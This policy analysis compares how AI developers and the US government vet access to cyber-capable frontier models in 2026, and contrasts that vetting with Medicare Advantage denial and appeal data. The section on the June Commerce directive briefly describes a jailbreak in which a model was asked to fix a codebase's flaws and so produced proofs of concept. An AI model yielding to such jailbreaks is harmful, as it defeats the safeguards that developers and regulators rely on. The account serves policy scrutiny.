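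Anthropic asks more of a company's own red team. The company must prove that it has a security program, for instance with a recognized security certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least 12 months. It must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide certifications, public research or a redacted test report to show that the team can do the work. Government red teams must meet the same requirements, except for the proof of a security program.

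Every Red Team applicant must also attest to security controls, including background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. These controls reduce the chance that a thief or a dishonest employee will misuse an approved account. But Anthropic accepts the organization's word that they are in place, at least at the application stage. Anthropic enforces the user limit automatically. If an organization exceeds the limit, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose access until it is back within the limit.

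None of the proofs establishes honesty. A certification shows that someone can break into systems, which skilled criminals can do and honest beginners can't. The client reference comes closest to showing legitimacy, because it means a client once gave the tester permission.

### A two-person firm with no public record

Suppose two testers registered a company 18 months ago and get all their work by word of mouth. They have no CVE credit, no accreditation, no published research and no website. They would have to qualify through Anthropic's list for small firms and meet all four of its requirements.

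The firm's registration is old enough. The firm has no public information about its testing services, but it can easily add a page to its own website. Anthropic accepts such a page and doesn't say how old it must be. A redacted report from a recent client job provides another item.

The remaining requirement, certification, is harder for a small firm to meet. Anthropic requires at least two certified testers whether a firm has two testers or ten, so both partners need a certificate. If one partner has ten years of experience but never took an exam, the firm doesn't qualify for the list, though a larger company could employ the same person and still qualify.

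The firm could instead submit a single recent CVE credit, which would replace all four items. Anthropic doesn't say how serious the flaw must be or how widely used the software must be. Finding a flaw demonstrates skill, but a patient impostor could also report one minor flaw in an obscure program. The partners could even use Defense Access, which covers bug bounty research, to look for such a flaw.

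Suppose both partners hold certificates and the firm applies for Red Team Access. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants that while it reviews the rest of the application, so the partners can start analyzing malware and checking flaws. If Anthropic then approves Red Team Access, they can also write exploits, but only for work on their own systems and for independent bug bounty or disclosure research. They still can't use the model on the client work that got them approved.

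They need separate approval for what Anthropic calls external use. The partners would apply to run a managed service, in which they operate the model themselves and the client sees only finished results that the partners have reviewed. They must describe the service and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. If it meets both targets, the firm can start client work after about three weeks, although Anthropic says demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews.

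Each additional service or product needs its own approval, and selling one without it is grounds for removal. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the distinction: someone with direct access can try to steer the model toward harm, while someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less room to do so.

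### Refusals and withdrawals

Applicants can't edit or cancel an application after submitting it. Anthropic emails them a decision or a request for more information. Its two-day and two-week targets aren't binding, whereas an insurer is legally required to answer a request for a scan within 15 days.

Refused applicants can try again after seven days, and Anthropic suggests doing so if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. To follow that advice, they need to know which evidence was weak, and Anthropic doesn't promise individual reasons. In early October it listed five general factors:

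- whether the organization's main business fits a program built for defense
- whether Anthropic can confirm who the organization is
- the legal environment it works in, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access
- whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers
- the tier it applied for

An honest testing firm could fail on the third or fourth factor because of its country or its customers, and better paperwork wouldn't help. Such refusals would be wrong denials, though they may be sensible given how much harm a wrong approval could do.

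Anthropic's program rules don't provide for an independent appeal, and they include no figures for applications, refusals, or refusals reversed on a second application. The seven-day wait before reapplying is better than OpenAI's August rule, which allowed no retries, and for an applicant who forgot a document it is faster than most insurance appeals. Reapplying offers little to someone whose first reviewer misread good evidence, because nobody outside Anthropic will look at the file.

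Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. By default, members must let Anthropic store their data so it can look for misuse, and people review some of the requests that automated systems flag. Anthropic can therefore examine what a user is actually doing with the model, whereas an insurer can audit a doctor's records after it pays.

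In 2026 Anthropic cut off users who had concealed their location and the purpose of their biology work. The cyber program wouldn't have changed what those users could do, because it leaves the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. The August post on biology warned that capable malicious actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

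A reviewer is more likely to catch a false location than a false purpose. An ID document or business registration gives some evidence of where an applicant is, but the reviewer learns an experiment's purpose mostly from the applicant's own description. A penetration tester's client can confirm having ordered the test. A biologist usually has only an employer or funder to confirm the purpose of the work, and if the whole laboratory is hiding that purpose, the employer's confirmation is very weak evidence.

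## US government decisions on who may use frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration intervened several times in decisions about who could use frontier models, the most capable AI systems at the time. An organization can pass every check that Anthropic or OpenAI sets and still lose access because of a government decision.

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
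| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 invites developers to let the government review their strongest models before release | President Trump | Protecting computer systems and the US lead in AI |
| June 12 | Anthropic needs a license before any foreign national may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Foreign military intelligence might use the models |
| June 26 | More than 100 US organizations get Mythos 5 back | The administration | They run or defend critical infrastructure |
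| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers | OpenAI, at the administration's request | Cybersecurity risk |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the license requirement | Lutnick | Anthropic's security commitments |
| July | The White House launches Gold Eagle and reportedly begins approving the companies' partner lists | White House | It denies approving AI releases |
| August | The administration finishes its review framework but doesn't publish it | White House | No clear reason |

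### Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model," a decision the NSA's director makes after consulting other officials.

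A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," which the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, though a separate passage comes closest by directing agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate.

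Taking part is voluntary, and the order may not be read as creating a mandatory license. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. An insurer that refuses to cover a scan must give its reasons and submit to external review, but the order does not require the government to do either when it leaves a hospital off the partner list.

### The June 12 directive

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the company launched Fable 5. It covered every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including those on Anthropic's own staff. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

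The letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details, and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Officials had described the method only verbally. It consisted largely of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find.

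The two accounts are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could also use a jailbreak. But a jailbreak that works only in narrow cases is a weak reason to cut off every user, and Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by any company.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organized by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the administration to reverse the decision. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon found the jailbreak, which let Fable write proofs of concept, short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams routinely write these to understand and repair flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Critics also expected that companies would remove defensive abilities to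 avoid the same treatment, while Chinese developers would keep theirs.

The signatories are experts whose technical judgment is worth taking seriously, but they also want these tools for their own work. Outsiders couldn't check whether officials had stronger evidence than the jailbreak that Anthropic and Moussouris saw.

The legal basis was also unusual. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a license to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to American chip exporters about particular customers in China. The rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

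It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the relevant rules cover the "release" of technology, such as handing over source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copy. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules already exempt finished software, even though a determined engineer could recover the source code from it.

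Four Members of Congress (2026) sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18. They asked what facts the decision was based on, whether other models had the same abilities, and what criteria and which official would determine when access returned. Anthropic could have applied for a license, but there were no published standards to guide it or the lawmakers. Customers had even less information, and suing is a slow and expensive remedy for losing a tool overnight. On June 23, Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington, arguing among other things that the law protects Fable's outputs as informational material.

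### Approved customers for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reports that more than 100 companies and institutions got access and that the administration didn't reveal how it vetted them. Members of Project Glasswing outside the United States still had to wait for access.

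Fable 5 stayed offline, so for a few days the government allowed the model with fewer safeguards while blocking the one with more. That makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted classifiers, which is also the reasoning behind the companies' own vetted access tiers. A small software firm that needed only Fable still had to wait.

Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fable returned on July 1 with its stricter new classifier, so honest users bore part of the burden of the settlement.

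OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 without a government order. The company wrote that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes the roughly 20 customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI didn't name them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to the government "picking the customers."

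On July 8 the administration cleared a broad release, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. Until then, a company that wanted to join the first 20 customers had no published rule to meet. It also had no formal decision to challenge, because officially OpenAI had chosen its own customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight."

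Both companies wanted a more predictable process, and Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that they were pressing the administration to put one in writing. Anthropic also supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress established a fair and transparent procedure by statute.

### Gold Eagle

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The June order had called for one to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. That part of the order does not cover choosing who may use a model.

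CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. One source said Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies got new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports both this account and a White House official's reply to CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

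The denial covers less than the report did, since a government could leave a model's release to the company and still review the list of people who get early access. If CNBC's sources were right, an applicant could meet a company's published requirements and then fail a second review whose requirements nobody outside government knew. The company would tell the applicant about the refusal but might not be free to explain it.

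### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary review framework by its August 1 deadline, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Two days later the White House declined to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4 officials discussed the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

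According to leaked details reported by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework covers closed models, which stay on the developer's servers, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Developers submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and the government holds them in secure environments, logs all access and restricts it even for the developer's employees.

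Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers would avoid a delay, but customers may prefer a rival model that the government has reviewed. The exclusion would also cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, although their developers probably would not have submitted them to a voluntary American review.

On September 9, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for security, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework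 is an incumbent advantage* that the previews had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. These duties apply to developers and do not specify how a hospital or a testing firm can become a trusted partner. As of December 2026, applicants can read Anthropic's evidence requirements, but the government's criteria for trusted partners, if it has written any, are not public.

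### Secrecy and voluntary participation

The government has a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because adversaries who knew the tests could work out which attacks it can and can't detect. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) acknowledges this while criticizing almost everything else about the arrangement. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that an early look at a model may also reveal dangers before attackers can exploit them, but that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join.

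Hickok mainly objects that outsiders cannot check the results. The order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a Tech Policy Press article, De Mooy (2026) first concedes that security review before release is reasonable. De Mooy then answers the secrecy argument with the example of export controls. For decades the government published thresholds, such as the key length at which encryption software needed a license, and kept its assessment methods classified. The government could do the same for AI by naming the abilities that trigger a review without revealing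 the test questions.

This is a strong reply, and it applies even more clearly to the choice of partners. Knowing that a water utility qualifies for early access wouldn't help anyone write an attack. Published criteria could help an impostor prepare a better application, but Anthropic has accepted that risk by publishing its own.

Critics also doubt that companies are free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what Commerce had done to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that it was free to refuse. The left-leaning think tank grants that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. It worries more that officials could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Adam Thierer of the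 free-market R Street Institute likewise called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime." There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons, but the current secrecy would probably hide it if they had.

### Proposals for published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed two changes in *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*. It objected that the NSA's director both helps set the benchmark and decides which models meet it, and that nobody can tell whether an organization is eligible to be a trusted partner.

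For the benchmark, the memo recommends using federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A center would test each model in a secure environment and report the result as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The government already buys cloud services this way, with independent assessors examining a product and federal officials deciding whether to accept the risk. FAS suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year.

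For partners, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes many federal technical standards, would publish criteria after inviting public comment. The memo offers four:

- The organization contributes to a critical infrastructure sector and can name a specific job that early access would serve.
- It has enough security to protect its access to the model.
- Its commercial gain from early access matches the public security benefit.
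- It logs its use of the model and accepts responsibility for it.

Applicants could have a business relationship with the developer, but they couldn't be chosen because of it. The government would recheck partners periodically. FAS estimates that drafting the criteria would cost $2.5 million.

The memo's precedent is CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that began in 2021 without clear published rules for membership. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join. The same could easily happen with AI, since officials who must choose quickly will tend to pick companies they already know.

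The criteria would still need much more detail. A reviewer can check whether an organization keeps logs, but FAS doesn't explain how to weigh commercial gain against public benefit, so two reviewers could easily reach opposite answers. Insurers had a similar problem with "generally accepted standards." They wrote detailed criteria themselves, which led to litigation over who should write them.

Independent assessment would also help developers more than applicants, because the research centers would test models and neither recommendation gives a rejected organization an appeal. The centers have no financial stake in the developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them. A similar tie would disqualify an external reviewer of insurance denials.

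De Mooy's proposal comes closer to a right of appeal, but it is for developers whose models the government restricts. They would get a written explanation with only narrow security redactions, a specified way to lift the restriction, and an appeal to a different government authority. If a review ran out of time, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a named legal power. De Mooy also wants the government to publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. In principle, both ideas would be simple to extend to organizations that apply to become partners. The government would publish how many applied and how many it refused, and an official who took no part in a refusal would review it on request.

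## Medicare Advantage: wrong denials and appeals

Medicare Advantage insurers already report how many requests they decide, how many they deny and how many denials they later reverse. De Mooy wants similar figures from the US government. These figures alone don't measure how many denials were mistakes. To estimate that, someone has to review a random sample of the denied requests again. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programs, did this for one week of denials in June 2019.

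### The 2022 audit

The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount per patient, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. The auditors wanted to know how many of the requests that insurers denied would have been approved under original Medicare, which the government runs itself and whose services Medicare Advantage must also cover.

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) covers 15 of the largest insurers, which enrolled nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage patients. They issued 282,830 denials from June 1 to June 7. Most were payment denials, or refusals to pay for care the patient had already received, and only 12,452 were refusals of prior authorization. The auditors drew 250 denials of each kind. A random sample of 500 would have included only about 22 prior authorization refusals. The auditors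 then threw out 70 cases that weren't real refusals, such as duplicate bills, which left 430.

Specialists in Medicare's billing and coverage rules compared each case with the rules the insurer had cited. In 162 cases, a physician also judged whether the patient needed the care. If that physician thought the care unnecessary, the denial normally counted as correct. If the physician thought it necessary, a panel of three physicians had to agree before the denial could count as wrong. This procedure favored the insurers, so the audit may have missed some wrong denials. The reviewers also had only the records the insurers sent.

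| | Prior authorization | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Share of denials that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Share that met the rules and that insurers reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Estimated wrong denials that week | 1,631 | 28,949 |

Insurers denied about 5% of prior authorization requests in 2018. If 13.3% of those denials were wrong, roughly one request in 150 was wrongly denied. If the week was typical, these 15 insurers would have wrongly denied almost 85,000 requests a year.

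Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong prior authorization denials when auditors requested the files three months later. However, they had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that a patient or doctor appealed. There were very few such cases, but they suggest that appeals worked for the people who made them and that most errors went uncorrected because nobody appealed.

### Causes of the wrong denials

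Many of the wrong prior authorization denials came from criteria that insurers had added to Medicare's. One insurer refused a lower-back MRI, estimated at $297, for a 91-year-old with worsening pain that ran down the leg. It refused because the patient hadn't completed six weeks of provider-directed treatment in the previous three months. The South Carolina insurer's policy has a similar requirement, but Medicare's national rule on MRIs doesn't. The panel judged the scan necessary because of the patient's age, diagnosis and earlier X-ray.

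Another insurer refused a $112 walker for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it allowed only one walking aid every five years and the patient already had a cane. The patient couldn't walk safely with the cane alone.

Insurers also refused to cover stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities because they thought cheaper care would be enough. In 2018 original Medicare paid an average of $20,124 for a stay in a rehabilitation facility, $11,592 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $3,089 for home health services. One insurer offered home services instead to a patient with bedsores who could stand for only a few minutes, but reversed the decision on appeal.

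Some insurers demanded documents that they didn't need. One refused a Botox treatment for a bladder condition, estimated to cost $3,674, because it believed it had no records of the patient's earlier use of the drug. The doctor had sent those records with the request.

Most of the wrong payment denials came from clerical and software errors. One insurer's system chose the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be out of network. The insurer found the fault only after the auditors requested the file, and reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests. Unlike a careless reviewer's mistake on a single file, a software fault repeats until someone notices it. The sample contained too few wrong denials to estimate how common each cause was among all denials.

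### The regulator's response

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations: to issue clearer guidance on internal criteria, improve audits, and have insurers address clerical and software errors.

A CMS (2023) rule has required insurers since 2024 to follow Medicare's national and local coverage rules. They may use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must base those criteria on widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature and make them public. HHS OIG recorded its recommendation on criteria as implemented in September 2023, the one on errors in December 2024 and the one on audits in July 2025.

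CMS first checked compliance in its 2024 audits. Its *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* concludes that insurers generally followed Medicare's coverage rules but warns readers not to judge insurers' performance from the first year. Auditors still found that some reviewers had overlooked clinical information that supported approval, and that a software error had caused wrongful denials. In April 2025 CMS fined seven insurers a total of about $435,000 for violations of all kinds found in these audits.

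A contract dispute then reduced the number of audits in 2025. According to CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, auditors again found that insurers had made coverage decisions without considering all the available information. Stricter rules about criteria can't prevent that kind of mistake.

It is hard to tell whether the reforms reduced wrong denials. CMS's auditors review a sample of denials at each insurer, but HHS OIG noted in 2022 that CMS doesn't calculate an error rate from these samples. Without a second audit like the one from 2019, there is nothing to compare with the 13%.

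### The insurers' objections

AHIP's *Federal Government’s Report on Medicare Advantage* (2022) pointed out that insurers approved 95% of requests and that the auditors had questioned only 33 of 247 prior authorization denials. It added that insurers reversed 7 of those 33 within three months. AHIP called the sample "extraordinarily small." The Better Medicare Alliance, which also supports Medicare Advantage, stressed that nearly nine in ten denials had followed Medicare's rules.

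The confidence interval reflects the imprecision of a small random sample, and even its lower end, 8.9%, would mean about 57,000 wrong denials a year at these insurers. It is fair to criticize the use of a single week, although AHIP gave no reason to think that week was unusual.

AHIP had a stronger argument when it said that many of the disputed cases reflected unclear guidance. In one, an insurer refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Under Medicare's rule on CT scans, there is no general requirement to try other tests first. But CMS allowed insurers to add evidence-based criteria that didn't contradict Medicare's, and HHS OIG couldn't determine whether CMS would have accepted this one. The 13% is therefore the share of denied requests that original Medicare would probably have approved. The share in which insurers broke the rules as they stood in 2019 may have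 been lower, though the patients went without the care either way.

According to a legal commentary co-written by Arushi Pandya, CMS said that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 9.5% of payment requests in 2018, about the same share as original Medicare. But two programs with the same denial rate can differ greatly in how many of their denials are wrong.

### Denials and appeals in 2024

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, uses the reports that insurers must send to CMS. Insurers made 52.8 million decisions and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in full or in part. A partial denial might approve 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials in full or in part.

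Insurers differ widely on every measure. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser Permanente to 19.9% at CVS Health, which owns Aetna. Kaiser overturned 51.0% of appealed denials and Centene 95.5%. UnitedHealth denied requests at three times Elevance's rate but required approval for far fewer services. The table's last column, denials per 100 patients, is the product of the other two.

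| Insurer | Requests per 100 patients | Share denied | Denials per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 100 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 220 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 300 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 290 | 12.3% | 36 |

The first three insurers denied about the same number of requests per patient. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will approve most requests, which lowers its denial rate without reducing the number of denials. AI companies' refusal rates would have the same weakness. If OpenAI required a million ordinary programmers to apply for Daybreak and approved almost all of them, its refusal rate would fall even if it treated penetration testers the same as before.

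### Why the 2025 figures aren't comparable

A federal rule required insurers to post their 2025 prior authorization figures on their websites by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected these figures for Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace. Medicaid covers mainly people with low incomes, and many states pay private insurers to manage it. The Marketplace sells individual insurance through HealthCare.gov.

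| Market and year | Share of requests denied | Share of appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025 | 14% | 47% |
| ACA Marketplace, 2025 | 18% | 43% |

KFF compiled the figures in the first two rows differently, so the change between them isn't good evidence that insurers became much stricter in a year. The 2024 data cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and include urgent requests. The 2025 percentages in the table cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, which enroll about 69% of Medicare Advantage patients. The 2025 overturn rate is also supposed to combine internal appeals with external review.

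The reported denial rate also depends on how insurers' rates are averaged. In 2025 insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of requests behind them, so KFF weighted each insurer by its enrollment. Suppose UnitedHealth and Elevance had equal enrollment and the 2024 figures shown above. Weighted by enrollment, their denial rates of 12.8% and 4.2% would average 8.5%. But Elevance would have handled three times as many requests as UnitedHealth, so only 6.4% of all requests would have been denied. The method used for 2025 would therefore raise the reported rate by about two percentage points without any change in either company's behavior.

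The missing counts also make it impossible to work out how many denials the insurers reversed in 2025. An insurer that reports 0% of appeals approved might have rejected every appeal or received none. CMS has proposed a rule that would make insurers publish the counts.

KFF found wide variation between insurers in 2025 as well. In Medicare Advantage, Elevance denied 5% of non-urgent requests and UnitedHealth 17%. UnitedHealth denied 11% in Medicaid and 21% in the ACA Marketplace. The published data don't show whether UnitedHealth judged similar requests differently in each program or received different kinds of requests.

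### What an overturn rate measures

In 2024, patients appealed 11.5% of 4.1 million denials, or about 470,000, and left more than 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000, which is 9.3% of all denials.

As with the Pennsylvania appeals, the patients who file probably have better cases than those who don't. Applying the 80.7% to the unchallenged denials too would make about 3.3 million denials wrong, which is probably too high. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal if the patient's case is strong, the care is expensive or the clinic has staff for the paperwork. A doctor who sees that the request didn't meet the criteria may order the X-ray that the insurer wants instead.

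The appeal figures also can't reveal how many unchallenged denials were wrong. Call that unknown share *u*, and assume for now that every reversal corrected a mistake and that every denial the insurer upheld was right. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *u* = 0.093 + 0.885*u*.

The appeal figures are consistent with any overall share of wrong denials from 9.3%, if every unchallenged denial was correct (*u* = 0), to 97.8%, if every one was wrong (*u* = 1). If the audit's 13.3% still held in 2024, *u* would be about 4.5%, so roughly one unchallenged denial in 22 would have been wrong, compared with four in five of the appealed ones. This is only an illustration, because it mixes data from different years, but it shows how misleading the 80.7% could be.

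Even the 9.3% isn't a firm minimum, because some reversals don't correct a mistake. If a doctor forgets to send proof of physical therapy and supplies it on appeal, the insurer can be right both to deny coverage and later to approve it. KFF mentions missing documents as a possible explanation for high overturn rates. AHIP made the same argument in June 2026, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*.

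A denial that is reversed after the provider sends new documents can still have been wrong, however. In the 2022 audit, an insurer took five weeks to approve a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer, and did so only after the provider appealed and sent more information. The auditors' physicians found that the original request had already justified the scan. Counting every denial reversed after new documents as correct would therefore misclassify this case.

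Medicare Advantage insurers may also reverse a denial to avoid the automatic external review, where a loss can lower their quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to concede the ones they get.

An overturn rate by itself reveals little about errors, as HHS OIG's figures for care after a hospital stay show. The figures cover 19 insurers in June 2024. Those for skilled nursing facilities come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, and those for the two more expensive kinds of care come from *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The last column is the product of the two before it.

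| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The overturn rate on appeal for nursing facilities is more than twice the rate for either of the other two, but insurers reversed a fairly similar share of all denials in each group. The ranking could change completely if the unchallenged denials were reviewed too. A patient who needs a nursing facility may be too ill to appeal. The first denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average.

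An overturn rate close to 100% is still a warning sign. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Either its first reviews were very unreliable or it chose not to defend them, and either way patients who didn't appeal were at a disadvantage. HHS OIG asked CMS to find out what was wrong with the first reviews, but CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

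### External review

An independent reviewer has no money at stake, so its decisions are better evidence of error than an insurer's reversals of its own denials. But the cases it reviews are even less representative of all denials, because most patients give up before reaching this stage.

California runs one of the best-known systems, Independent Medical Review. Patients in most of the state's health plans can take a refusal to the Department of Managed Health Care, which sends disputes over medical necessity to independent doctors. The department reports that in recent years about two-thirds of patients who applied got the treatment they wanted. That share includes patients whose insurers approved the treatment before a reviewer ruled. The department handles only a few thousand cases a year for plans that cover about 30 million people, so the figure covers a very small and persistent group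 of patients.

California also publishes a summary of each decision without the patient's name. Doctors and patients can look up how reviewers treated similar requests, and researchers can check whether particular insurers keep losing the same argument. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish similar summaries for refused applicants, if they removed any details that would help an impostor.

According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that the automatic independent review in Medicare Advantage encourages insurers to look closely at first appeals. Medicaid managed care and the ACA Marketplace have no automatic review, and their insurers overturn fewer denials. If OIG is right, a high overturn rate could partly reflect a good appeals system. Overturn rates also depend on who decides, since judges who hear similar Medicare appeals differ widely in how often they side with the patient.

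Original Medicare requires prior authorization for only a few kinds of service, and overturned 28.7% of appealed denials in 2022. The rate was 63.9% for wheelchairs and other medical equipment but 22.2% for certain hospital outpatient services. The patients and services differ from those in Medicare Advantage, so Original Medicare's lower overall rate doesn't prove that the government's own reviewers make fewer mistakes.

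### Medicare's sample of paid claims

Original Medicare looks for wrong approvals with its Comprehensive Error Rate Testing program. Each year reviewers take a random sample of claims, ask providers for the medical records and check whether Medicare should have paid. MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that 6.55% of payments, about $28.8 billion, were improper in fiscal year 2025.

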